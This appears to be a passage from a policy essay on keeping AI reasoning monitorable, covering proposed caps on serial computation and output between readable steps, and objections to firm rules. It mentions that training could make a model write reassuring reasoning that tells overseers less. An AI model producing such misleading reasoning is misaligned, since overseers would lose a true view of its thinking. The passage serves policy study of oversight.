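A developer or regulator could go beyond disclosure and limit how many serial operations a model may perform without a readable step. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, once put the cutoff for systems that mainly reason in text at 100,000 such operations, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* By Roger's count, a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so that limit would allow 250 passes. By Redwood's count, the 60-layer model would exceed it after 20 passes. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the counting method as well as the number.

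Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute objects that such a limit may offer little protection. Complexity theorists he consulted said that limiting a circuit's depth rules out much only if the limit is very low. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* finds this plausible because, in experiments with open models, 1.3 times as many layers were enough to double the time horizon without written reasoning, though its author is not very confident in that figure. The essay also argues that a 32-layer model run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, so a rule against looping would target the wrong thing. The greater worry is that developers can add loops more easily than layers after training.

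Another option is to limit how much a model may output between readable steps. Sheffield and colleagues note that a strict limit could cause problems for real-time robots, which may need to produce a lot of output with little computation. They suggest handling such cases individually. They are also wary of requiring reasoning to look like clear English. A developer might meet that requirement by training the model to write reassuring text, and the reasoning would then look better but give an overseer less information.

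Korbak and colleagues object more broadly to firm commitments. Training that directly corrects a model's reasoning might make the model safer, even if it also makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence, and an absolute rule against it could prevent that. They prefer that developers weigh monitorability against other safety benefits. OpenAI takes a similar position on Astra's successors, saying it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.
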